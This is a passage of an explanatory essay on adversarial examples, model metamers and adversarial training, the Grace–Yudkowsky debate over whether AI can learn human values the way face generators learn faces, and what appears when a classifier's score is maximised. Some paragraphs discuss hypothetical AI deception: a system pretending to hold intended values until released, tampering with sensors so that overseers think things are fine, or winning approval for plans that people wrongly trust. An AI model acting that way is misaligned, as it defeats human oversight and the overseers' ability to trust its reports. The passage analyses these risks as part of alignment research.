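A network can also have adversarial examples when there is no hidden pattern to find. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task whose correct rule is known. Each "image" is a list of 500 numbers giving the position of a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere the point is on. The correct rule is to compute the point's distance from the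 centre and compare it with any threshold between 1 and 1.3.

A standard network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. But when the researchers searched the surface of the inner sphere for errors, they found them close to typical points. The nearest error was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

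To see what had gone wrong, they used a simpler network whose rule they could write down. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "inner" if the total is below 1 and "outer" if it is above. The rule is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², which is about 0.59, and 1. Trained on a million points, this network also made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but well over half of its α values lay outside that range. (Gilmer and colleagues give the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another.)

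The errors cancel out at a random point on the inner sphere, because each z² is about 1/500 and the total is therefore close to the average of all the α values. If that average is 0.8, the total will be about 0.8 on the inner sphere and about 1.35 on the outer one, and the network will classify both correctly. But at the point on the inner sphere where z₁ = 1 and every other coordinate is zero, the total is just α₁, so if α₁ is 1.2, the network puts the point on the wrong sphere. Random sampling practically never produces such a point.

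Gilmer and colleagues then proved that in this task, any model with a small share of errors has an error near most points. In n dimensions, if a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and 1% errors, this limit is about 0.10. Cutting the errors to one in a million only raises it to about 0.21. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) contains related theorems. According to one, if a region of a high-dimensional sphere isn't too small, nearly every point on the sphere is a short step away from it.

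The account from Ilyas and colleagues suggests that a model's criterion includes an extra feature that does predict the label. The sphere task suggests instead that a model can use the right features in the wrong proportions, as the simple network does. More data can correct this fault. When Gilmer and colleagues gave the simple network an unlimited supply of new points, all 500 values came out right. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which yields a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

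It is doubtful how much of this applies to photographs, because they don't fill their space evenly as points on a sphere do. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.7% of digits, and the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. They described a hypothetical set of errors that would cover 1% of digits and have an average distance of 6.59. So the error rate alone doesn't require errors to be as close to the digits as the network's were.

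*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) starts from the fact that real data vary in far fewer dimensions than the space they lie in. Natural pictures may form something like a thin sheet in the space of all possible pictures, and a boundary that is correct on the sheet can still be wrong just off it. This can't be the full explanation either, because the errors on the spheres were on the data surface itself.

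The cause of adversarial examples was still an open question in 2025 and 2026. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another possible cause, superposition, in which a representation holds more features than it has dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, argues that high-dimensional geometry is probably not enough to explain adversarial examples in practice. It also treats the sphere results as a warning, not as proof that robust recognition of real images is impossible. For trained image classifiers, the mislabelled-set experiment is stronger evidence because it used real pictures and could easily have failed.

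### Whether the same changes affect people

If the faint patterns are real, people might respond to them slightly without noticing. Early evidence for this was mixed. Zhou and Firestone (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 2019) found that people could guess fairly reliably how a machine had labelled images made to fool it, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) objected that the agreement was weak, varied a lot between people and images, and seemed to come from educated guesses based on things like colour. When they controlled the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell to near chance.

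Elsayed and colleagues instead altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, after adding a stage to each network that imitates the blur of the human eye. Each of their 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, which keeps the amount of disturbance the same but mostly stops it from fooling networks. The alterations influenced people's answers.

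Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that the alterations in an experiment of this design raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. But these changes were large enough to notice, and they might simply have covered up something important, such as a cat's ears.

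Their next three experiments avoided this problem by using smaller changes and giving people unlimited time. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the researchers altered one version so that networks would classify it as a sheep and the other so that they would classify it as a chair. The photograph showed neither, so its actual content couldn't guide the choice. The maximum change to any pixel value ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Each experiment had almost 400 participants, who picked the version altered towards the given class 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the size of the change.

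The effect is reliable but small. It fits the idea that networks pick up statistical regularities that people are also slightly sensitive to. But the networks changed their answers outright, while nobody in these experiments mistook the photograph for a sheep. People and networks may use some of the same evidence but weigh it very differently.

### Images that a model represents alike

A classifier can be right nearly all the time while ignoring much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues studied the task of telling which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. They calculated that in 2,000 dimensions, a rule that uses only 38% of the coordinates would make about one error in 10¹⁴ points. But if a point on the inner sphere is moved to the outer one by stretching only the coordinates that the rule ignores, its true class changes and the rule still gives the old answer. Jacobsen and colleagues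 found something similar with real images. On both MNIST and ImageNet, they could change the content that determines the class of almost any image without changing the network's internal values. They partly blame the standard loss, which rewards a network for getting the label right. Once a few cues are enough for that, training does little to make the network represent the others.

Model metamers can help find such blind spots without guessing in advance what they are. The term comes from the study of colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. If g(x) is the list of numbers a model computes from an image x at some stage, a model metamer of x is an image x′ with g(x′) almost equal to g(x). When people classify x′ differently from x, the model has discarded information they use to tell the two apart.

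Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made each metamer by adjusting random noise until the model's values at the chosen stage matched those for a photograph. They kept a metamer only if this match was far closer than the match between random pairs of photographs and the model gave the metamer and its photograph the same label. People then sorted the images into 16 everyday categories.

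Metamers from the early stages of a network looked much like the original photographs. People recognized fewer of those from later stages, and at the last stages they were close to chance, which is about 6%. Many of these last images looked like noise. The pattern was the same for all ten standard networks in the main comparison, five of which had trained on larger collections of images. Metamers from networks trained without category labels were no easier to recognize. Metamers from shape-preferring networks, trained on repainted photographs as in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, were no easier either, so a preference for texture can't be the cause.

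A matching label alone would reveal little about the model's concept of a cow, because a classifier has to pick one of its categories for every image, even noise. But the representations of the noise and the cow matched as well, so any other program that works from the same representation would also have great difficulty telling them apart. People agree that the noise doesn't show a cow, so there is a human standard to compare the model with.

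Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, whereas adversarial examples often fool several networks. These failures suggest that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, which is consistent with how D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks differed once the pictures became unusual. The metamers that other networks recognised tended to be the ones that people recognised.

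People might have private blind spots too. Feather and colleagues couldn't rule this out, because they couldn't read and match the activity in a person's brain as they could in a network. *MAME* describes a way to explore metamers using people's responses as feedback. Feather and colleagues argue that such blind spots aren't an unavoidable part of recognition, mainly because certain changes to a network's training or design greatly reduce them.

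Passing the metamer test proves little by itself, because a program with no concepts could pass it. A program that just stored every pixel would pass, since its only metamers would be copies of the original image.

### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training, the main remedy for adversarial examples, also affects metamers. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image by the highest loss that any permitted change can cause:

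minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, y is the image's label and ε is the limit on the size of the change. In each round of training, an inner search alters the images in small steps to make the loss as high as it can, pulling an image back whenever it goes past the limit. This search isn't guaranteed to find the worst change. An outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.

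Adversarial training changes what a network learns, as the invisible brightness pattern shows. Reversing the pattern takes a change of length 2. If the limit is 3, the inner search can reverse it in every picture, so a network that relies on it will have a high loss. Changing a cow's visible shape into a horse's normally takes a much larger change, so shape remains useful. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way of imposing a human preference about which features count. The network stops using some features that do predict the label, so it may be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

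*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an early success by Madry and colleagues, who adversarially trained a classifier on handwritten digits. Changes to an image didn't fool the classifier until they reached a length of about 4. At that size, the changes that fooled it made sense to a person, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7.

That example also shows a weakness in adversarial training. Because the altered images keep their labels, the network learns that no change within the limit ever matters, but sometimes one does. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes that turned an image into a different class according to human labellers. Classifiers that were robust to these changes, in some cases provably, kept the original label and so were wrong. Tramèr and colleagues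 conclude that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make classifiers worse on invariance-based ones. Jacobsen likewise found that adversarially trained classifiers were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers.

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every vision model they tried, while training with random changes of the same size did not. This is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' finding because the two studies concern different images. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that alter the class, which adversarial training teaches a model to ignore. Metamers start from noise and can end up very far from the original photograph. Adversarial training seems to make a network respond to many large differences that people see and it would otherwise miss, but it also seems to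 make the network miss small changes to the training images that matter to people.

Metamers from late stages were still less recognisable than photographs in every adversarially trained network. Among 25 adversarially trained vision models, the correlation between robustness and how recognisable their metamers were was 0.31 and not statistically significant, so a robustness score can't replace a test of what the model ignores.

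### Small changes that people do see

Gaziv and colleagues asked whether the changes that fool an adversarially trained network would also change what people see. They took four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at limits of 1, 3 and 10. With each network, they altered photographs by up to 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Random changes of that size don't affect what people recognise.

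The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no burst of noise afterwards. They then chose one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Changes designed with the ordinary network had very little effect. Changes of length 30 designed with the network trained at a limit of 3 led people to choose a category other than the original one about 90% of the time. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on very brief viewing.

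In a second experiment, the researchers tried to steer people towards a particular category. From a picture of a dog, for example, they made eight versions, one aimed at each of the other categories. People chose the intended category 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending the picture with a real photograph from the intended category, within the same limit, had no effect. The method also worked on photographs from unrelated sources (55%) and on pure noise (70%), although the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

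These altered pictures are no longer adversarial examples in the original sense, because h(x′) has changed along with f(x′). They also violate the assumption that a small change doesn't change the class. Nearly all the ways to change a picture by 30 look like noise, but a few turn a dog into a passable cat. The adversarially trained network produced some of these changes, which an ordinary network could not.

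### Agreement beyond the trained limit

The most effective network in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment had adversarial training with changes of up to 3, yet it guided people's answers with changes of up to 30. The training didn't guarantee this, so it is good evidence that the network had come to rely on features that people use too. It counts against the sceptical reading that adversarial training just makes a network ignore small changes and otherwise leaves its criterion as it was. If that were so, agreement with people should break down soon after the limit used in training. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues along these sceptical lines that the method patches symptoms, by making a network rely less on certain features, without fixing the underlying problem.

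This result is weaker evidence that the network shares human concepts. The changes had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as much as they shifted those of a second network of the same kind. People also had to choose one of nine broad animal categories, so they could choose "bird" for a picture with something like a beak and feathers even if it didn't look much like a bird. The experiment tested only changes that the network responds to, so it couldn't reveal features that people require and the network ignores. Metamers test for such features, and adversarially trained networks still failed that test in part.

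The type of limit also matters. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained with a different limit, on the largest change to any single pixel value, were significantly less effective at steering people's answers. A person's concept of a dog doesn't depend on a particular way of measuring distances between images, so this result suggests that part of the network's criterion still comes from how it was trained. The commenter raises a related problem with using adversarial training beyond image recognition. It requires a list of permitted changes and correct labels for the results, and nobody has either in advance for large changes.

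Both sets of experiments date from 2023, and Gaziv and colleagues tested only one network design, so the results don't settle how closely the strongest vision models of 2026 would match people's judgments. They do show that changing only the training can reduce the mismatch. The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about, among other things, whether more data and larger networks could remove the rest.

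## The argument from computer-generated faces

Yudkowsky's side of that disagreement goes back at least to 2009, when he argued that human value is fragile. He thought that if somebody tried to list everything that makes a future good and forgot one item, a powerful AI following the list could produce a future that people would find nearly worthless. If the missing item were boredom, for instance, the AI might find one perfect moment and repeat it forever.

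One reply compares values with faces. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, made this comparison in about 2019 and again in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that leaving out the nose also ruins a face, yet programs that learn from photographs produce new faces with noses. She suggests that a system trained on examples of human values might come similarly close to matching them. Her conclusion about values depends on a claim about a visual category, that machines have learned what a human face looks like.

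### From noses to values

Yudkowsky's examples set one component of value to zero and leave the rest unchanged. Grace finds it odd to call this fragility, because the examples reveal little about what happens when every component is slightly off. She thinks we should expect small errors of that kind from a system that has learned to imitate something from a lot of data.

Her evidence comes from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that displays computer-generated faces. She reproduced eight of them without picking the best ones, and reports that almost none of the faces on the site are blatantly misshapen. She once saw a person whose face was neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such failures very rare if they wanted to.

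Grace thinks an adult listing human values may forget boredom for the same reason a child drawing a face may forget the nose, which is that both are working from memory. In 2009, writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan for building an AI. She guesses that people remembered the conclusion and didn't revise it when deep learning arrived.

She extends the argument from faces to values by defining d as the distance between the values people try to teach a system and the values it ends up with. People also learn their values partly from examples, so differences between people's values should arise in a similar way and be about as large as d. More training data should make d smaller. If a machine learned her values as well as machines learn faces, she thinks it could plausibly carry them out better than she does. She makes one large exception for a system that understood its situation,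 because it might pretend to have the intended values until people released it. In that case, its real values could be almost anything.

This last step is an argument by analogy, so it depends on how much learning a face resembles learning a value, and on whether the nose was a fair test.

### Is a missing nose the right error to look for?

The faces on the website came from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. This kind of system consists of two networks that train together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator looks at a mixture of real photographs and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. If the mixture is half and half, the best possible estimate for an image x is

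D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_real(x) is how likely x is to turn up among the photographs and p_gen(x) is how likely the generator is to produce it. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator's estimates for its images go up.

Suppose every generated face lacked a nose. Hardly any photographs show such a face, so D would be close to zero for all the generated images, and training would change the generator a great deal. A nose missing from every face is therefore about the easiest error for training to remove. If only one generated face in a million lacked a nose, the defect would add almost nothing to the average error, and training would do little to correct it.

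Boredom is probably like the nose in this respect. People change the song, leave the party and give up stamp collecting, so a system that predicted human choices without a notion of boredom would constantly be wrong. Grace seems right here that we shouldn't expect a trained system to lose part of a concept just because the concept has many parts.

Ege Erdil, who discussed her essay with Ronny Fernandez in a recorded conversation, didn't dispute that the generator puts in noses. He said he would expect a badly aligned AI to look fine too on the kinds of cases it had trained on. He worried about the small fraction of cases where it might fail badly.

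Eight faces are too few to learn much about such cases. If 31% of the site's faces were defective, a random set of eight would have no defects about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, someone would have to look at about three million faces and find nothing wrong. Erdil guessed, without counting, that one or two in a million would look very unrealistic. Grace had seen many more than eight faces, but neither of them could measure errors that rare.

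Erdil also pointed out that face generators took more than one round of training to get this good. Developers and users repeatedly saw failures, and developers fixed them. They could work this way because a bad picture of a face does almost no harm.

Image generators are known for drawing hands with six fingers, the wrong number of apples, shop signs in garbled lettering, and clocks that show ten past ten whatever time the user asked for. These errors look quite different from a missing nose. Their frequency depends so much on the model and the request that no single rate describes them. For example, a generator asked for eleven people each holding up three fingers has dozens of chances to draw a finger wrong, but it has none in a portrait cropped at the shoulders.

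A six-fingered hand has all the parts a hand should have, and any small patch of it looks right, so the wrong number of fingers shows only when one looks at the whole hand. The clock shows the typical time instead of the right one, since clocks in advertisements conventionally show about ten past ten. Vision-language models made a similar mistake when they gave four as the number of legs on a five-legged dog. Faces may be an unusually favourable example, because the typical arrangement is nearly always correct in a standard portrait.

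The equivalent for values would be a system that cares about everything people care about but gets the relations between those things wrong. Grace considers an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, and one that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, and finds it hard to see why either would be a disaster. Her more troubling example is an AI that accurately observes how often people fail to act, makes the single mistake of concluding that they want things to stay as they are, and crushes any attempt to improve them.

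Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that a small error everywhere would do little harm. But they expect a system's concept of what is good to be nearly perfect in simple, familiar situations and completely wrong in some others. Similarly, a face generator might draw excellent portraits but fail to draw a face pressed against a window. So "close" has to mean more than close on average, though how much error of each kind people could tolerate is a separate question.

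### Modelling, scoring and pursuing

Much of the argument over faces comes from people using "learn a concept" for different abilities.

Modeling a concept means capturing what its instances are like. A face generator does this by approximating p(x), the distribution of face photographs, and drawing new images from it. Scoring a concept means giving any image x, however strange, a number s(x) for how well it fits the concept. Pursuing a concept means choosing actions that bring about things that fit it. One simple way is to search many possible images or plans for the one with the highest score.

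People can have one of these abilities without the others. A film critic may judge films well but be unable to make one. A con artist has an excellent model of how an honest person behaves but doesn't try to be honest.

Rare errors also matter much more in some of these activities than in others. Suppose one random image in a million shows only coloured noise but gets a top score from a scoring model. Someone who draws a thousand images at random has about a 0.1% chance of seeing such an image. A program that searches a billion images for the highest score will find about a thousand of them, and it will choose one if no real face scores as high.

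Grace's evidence is about modelling, since the website's faces show that a generator can capture what photographs of faces are like. Yudkowsky's example of a perfect moment repeated forever is about pursuing a goal, because it requires a powerful system that searches for whatever rates best on an incomplete list of criteria.

Yudkowsky had used faces in his own example in 2008, when he criticised Bill Hibbard's proposal to train an AI to recognise happiness from people's expressions, voices and body language, and to make happiness its goal. Yudkowsky imagined such an AI producing tiny molecular smiley faces, or perhaps tiny, very realistic sculptures of human faces. A person would know at once that nobody wanted these. One participant in the online debate about Grace's essay pointed out that the AI in this example can model a face very well, so good face generators don't contradict the example.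 Others in that debate said the problem had always been whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would understand them.

Jacob Cannell, who sided with Grace, had a good answer to this. The sculptor in Yudkowsky's example is already superintelligent, but designers who want to build human values into a system need an accurate model of those values earlier, while they can still decide what the system will pursue. When Yudkowsky was writing, few people expected machines to learn concepts as complex as faces so long before they became dangerous. Cannell took their success with faces as a hopeful sign that machines could learn values early too.

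The point about timing strengthens Grace's argument. But getting a system to pursue what it has modelled is a further step, and generated portraits can't provide evidence about that step because a face generator doesn't pursue anything.

### The "maximally facelike" image

The most quoted objection came from Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fernandez had asked for his opinion on Twitter, and a colleague copied the answer into the debate. Soares wrote, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AIs can figure out what a face is, but said that if you ask them for the most facelike thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face. His other objections included the difficulty of aiming an AI at a human concept even when the AI has that concept.

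"Most facelike" can mean two things, and the first reply to Soares used the meaning that suits generators. StyleGAN's random inputs come from a normal distribution, so the most probable input is a list of zeros. A commenter fed zeros to a version of StyleGAN and posted the result, an ordinary face.

This test is slightly odd because the most probable input, all zeros, is far from the inputs the generator normally receives. With 512 random numbers, a typical input lies about 22.6 units from zero (the square root of 512). Another commenter noted that the most probable input needn't give the most probable image, since a generator can turn large regions of its input space into nearly the same picture. He still expected the result to hold.

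The larger trouble is that the most probable example of something may be a poor example of it. One of Soares's defenders illustrated this with essays. If you ask a language model for the single most likely essay, you may get one word, or the same word over and over. Somebody who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way to tell which essays are excellent. On this reading the most facelike image is the one with the highest s(x), and a face generator has no need to find it. (What image classifiers produce under such a search is an experimental matter, and people had been running the experiment for years.)

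Cannell thought the objection rested on a misunderstanding of how modern image generators work. Most are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise that researchers have added to photographs. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The result is something like a random draw from the distribution of training images. No step searches for the most facelike image. He argued that more computing power makes the pictures more realistic and never makes them monstrous.

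This is correct for plain sampling, but many generators also let the user steer. One common method combines the model of images in general, p(x), with a classifier's probability that the image shows the requested thing c, and draws images in proportion to

p(x) · P(c | x)^w.

When w is 1, the standard rules of probability imply that this gives a representative sample of images that show c. Higher values favour images that the classifier rates as especially likely to show c. Suppose an ordinary face, image A, is 100 times as common as a strange one, image B, and the classifier gives A a 90% probability of being a face and B 99%. With w at 1, the generator is about 91 times as likely to produce A as B, but with w at 100, it is about 140 times as likely to produce B as A.

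So whether a generator "maximises nothing" depends on a setting. Cannell described the same effect in diffusion models that produce plans instead of pictures. Increasing the scoring model's influence gives plans that score higher but are less realistic. He saw this as a reason to use a moderate setting, as people do with images. Soares's defender saw the moderate setting as the whole problem, because it keeps the output close to what is typical, and someone who asks a powerful AI for help may want something atypical, such as a cure for a disease nobody can yet treat.

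Jenner and Treutlein similarly argued that the face example shows machines can produce more of what they have already seen, but that there are no examples of superhuman performance to learn from in this way. Erdil argued that a system which only imitated human decisions might work faster and more cheaply than people, but would repeat their mistakes and never find a good plan that no person would have thought of. Cannell replied that a planning system can also learn from simulated futures, which needn't resemble anything people have done. He added that developers can keep training the scoring model as the planner improves.

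Soares's defender predicted that if a diffusion model were trained on every kind of image except faces, then steered with a classifier that recognises faces, good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. Nobody in the exchange ran this test. It is a better analogue than the website's portraits for the case the two sides disagree about, because a future much better than the present is also missing from the training data. If the steered model produced decent faces, that would be strong evidence for Cannell's side.

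Two further replies limit what Soares's demand could prove, even if no machine ever met it. First, nobody knows what image would most strongly excite the face-detecting parts of a human brain. It might look just as grotesque, in which case people would fail the test too. Second, people don't seek out whatever would most strongly excite their own concepts. Someone who wants a friend doesn't search for the creature that most excites their sense of friendliness, and an AI might not work that way either.

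This second reply seems right about people. It implies that an unreliable score is dangerous mainly in systems that search hard for high scores. But AI developers build such systems, because searching this way is an obvious way to get results better than the examples. A participant on Soares's side noted that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act to earn a high score, was still widely used.

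### How far values resemble faces

Grace's earlier version of the argument had started a long debate about whether "close to human values" has a definite meaning. One critic objected that distance depends on how you measure it. Two descriptions of a good future might look almost identical to a person but be far apart in a machine's representation, or the reverse. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that machine learning is good at finding suitable measures of distance. He compared this to vision, where simple handwritten rules would also have been very fragile but learned ones work.

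Shah and the critic agreed about ordinary objects more than they had expected to. Shah thought that adversarial examples existed because existing image collections were too limited to teach human concepts. Given more varied images, along with touch, sound and the chance to act and see what happens, he expected a vision model to acquire roughly the human concept of a tree, though it might miss Christmas trees. The critic accepted this for trees but not for values.

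His first reason was that trees form a natural cluster of similar things, which is useful for predicting the world, whereas a system could predict the world perfectly well without treating anything as valuable. He also argued that values depend on how people would respond to situations that never come up, and that people agree far more about what a tree is than about what is good, or even what a value is.

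The argument from prediction is weaker than it looks, because much of what a modern AI learns from was written, photographed or chosen by people, and it is hard to predict what people do without some model of what they want. The argument from situations that never come up is stronger, and it applies equally to recognizing cows on beaches. With values, the untested cases include most of the futures a powerful AI could bring about.

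In his conversation with Erdil, Fernandez pointed out a difference that may matter more than any of these. People can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly just by looking at it, but they can't judge a plan that way, because what matters about a plan is what happens afterwards. Fernandez had thought the part about values was the best thing in Grace's essay and Erdil thought it the weakest, but they agreed that this difference was important.

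A picture of a face succeeds if it looks like a face to a careful viewer. Its pixels may contain traces that only a computer can detect, but it is still a picture of a face. A plan, however, can look excellent and be terrible. Fernandez gave the example of a guard whose job is to keep a diamond in a room. In some outcomes, the diamond is gone but everyone who checks thinks it is still there. Jenner and Treutlein use a similar case, in which an AI tampers with the sensors people use to see whether things are going well.

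The difference affects training. Suppose people approve 100 plans, and 10 have terrible consequences that nobody noticed. A system that learns to predict approval perfectly will recommend all 100. More examples labelled the same way won't help, because the fault is in the labels, as it was in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class. This is a failure of outer alignment in the broad sense of the term, which is why Jenner and Treutlein say that even a perfect prediction of people's answers would be unsafe to optimise.

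Erdil added that training could make the problem worse, because a system can earn approval either by finding good plans or by predicting what its judges will approve of. Drawing a face is much simpler than simulating the person who views it, so training a system to draw faces shouldn't lead it to simulate the viewer. For plans, though, the world may be so complicated that predicting the judges' approval is easier than predicting the consequences.

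Fernandez suggested getting around the problem by training a model to give a high score only to situations that people were confident were good, and a low score to any that they disliked, disagreed about or felt unsure of. Erdil replied that the AI might then propose situations that people would wrongly feel sure were good. Fernandez accepted this and concluded that Grace had removed complexity as the obstacle, but that people still needed a way to get an AI to reveal what it knows about a plan that they can't see for themselves. Erdil thought that fragility was still part of the problem too, because one mistake by a very powerful system might be impossible to correct.

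They also differed over how far to trust the face generator. Fernandez said that he would rely on it even if the fate of the world depended on drawing a human face. Erdil answered that drawing faces was the task it was trained to do, but that he would not let a powerful optimiser use the same network to determine what counts as a face.

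## What appears when a model's score for a concept is maximised

Erdil's worry about letting an optimiser rely on a face network suggests an experiment like one a commenter on Grace's 2019 post had already proposed. The proposal was to find the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and see whether it looks like a cat to people. If it does, the commenter reasoned, then by analogy a future that a machine rated as perfect would also be pretty good.

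The commenter wanted to distinguish two ways a score can fail, both named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims looks for cases where the score is wrong, as an attacker does when making an adversarial example. In extremal Goodhart, someone sincerely looks for the highest score and ends up with unusual cases, where the score no longer tracks what it tracks in ordinary ones. Adversarial examples prove that a classifier's score is badly wrong on some images, but perhaps only an adversary would ever find those images.

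### Climbing the score pixel by pixel

Nobody can try every image, so researchers usually search by gradient ascent. Let s(x) be the score that a network gives image x for "cat". The search starts from random noise or a nearly uniform picture. For each of the picture's 150,528 colour values, the computer works out how fast s would rise if that value rose slightly. This list of rates is the gradient, ∇s(x). The computer then moves every value a little, in proportion to its rate:

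x_new = x + η ∇s(x)

Here η is the step size. The computer repeats the calculation on each new picture, hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers make adversarial examples the same way, except that those must stay close to an original picture.

The image that maximises the "cat" score rarely looks like a cat. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes it as full of noise and meaningless fine patterns to which the network responds strongly. This can happen because many tiny changes add up to a large increase in the score. Suppose that moving one of the image's 150,528 colour values by 0.01 in the right direction adds only 0.0001 to the score. Moving all of them adds about 15. If the "cat" score starts at 2 and the scores of the other 999 classes stay at 0, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.7% to 99.996%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar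 colours, but nothing in the formula keeps them similar, so the changes can look like static.

The network's design also adds patterns. Many networks skip positions as they shrink an image from layer to layer, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation for the noise, though they don't claim to understand it fully.

It also matters which number the search maximises. The probability of "cat" would rise just as far if the cat score stayed at 2 and the scores of all the other classes fell by 15, so a search can succeed by removing every hint of a dog or a truck without adding anything of a cat. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures by maximising the class score before its conversion into a probability. (They allow that the probability may simply be harder to climb.)

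### Pictures that fool a classifier completely

The best-known version of the experiment came before the commenter's proposal. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that scored highly on AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They mainly used simulated evolution. Their program kept the highest-scoring picture so far for each of the 1,000 classes, altered pictures at random, and replaced a class's picture whenever an altered one scored higher for that class.

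In one version of the experiment, the program altered individual pixels. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes it had found images resembling static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. In the other version, a small formula generated each picture by turning positions into colours, a method that favours symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence was 88.11%, about as high as for real photographs, though people still wouldn't have recognised most of the pictures. Gradient ascent reached 99.99% confidence with images that were also mostly unrecognisable.

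These pictures had some features of the objects the network took them for. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitches on white. Many pictures repeated one motif, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. So the tidy, symmetrical look came from the formula, while the stitches and colours came from the classifier. The same kind of formula could also produce recognisable objects, and had done so on a website where people chose which pictures survived.

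Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped for recognisable images and hadn't set out to fool the network. This suggests that the bad cases can be found without an adversary.

Cats and dogs were the hardest classes to fool. ImageNet has many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have learned these animals better because it saw so many of them. Alternatively, it may be hard to find a picture that gets a high probability for one breed of spaniel, because the picture must also score low for all the breed's relatives. If the second explanation is right, the difficulty of fooling the network is little evidence of how well it has learned what a cat is.

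They attribute the fooling images mainly to what a classifier learns. It estimates P(c | x), the probability of class c given the image, without having to estimate p(x), how likely the image is to occur at all. A score of 99.99% for "starfish" means roughly that if the image belongs to one of the classifier's thousand classes, it is almost certainly a starfish. On that reading, the commenter's test uses the classifier to measure how good an example of a starfish the picture is, which it never learned to do. This is a fair defence of the classifier, but it doesn't help anyone who planned to use the score that way.

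Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn to reject such pictures by putting fooling images into a new class and retraining. For a network that reads handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, and evolution still produced new fooling images. For an ImageNet network, retraining reduced the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the website to the fooling class, so it had at least partly learned to detect a style of drawing.

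Plain gradient ascent still produced noise in 2025 with much better models, so the result is unlikely to be due entirely to the weakness of AlexNet, which mislabelled over 40% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

### Adding constraints to the search

To get pictures that people can interpret, researchers restrict the search. Olah and colleagues arrange the restrictions from weak to strong. A weak one penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the picture at each step, which removes fine noise but also softens real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these small changes can build up. The strongest kind searches only among pictures that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and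 what came from the generative model.

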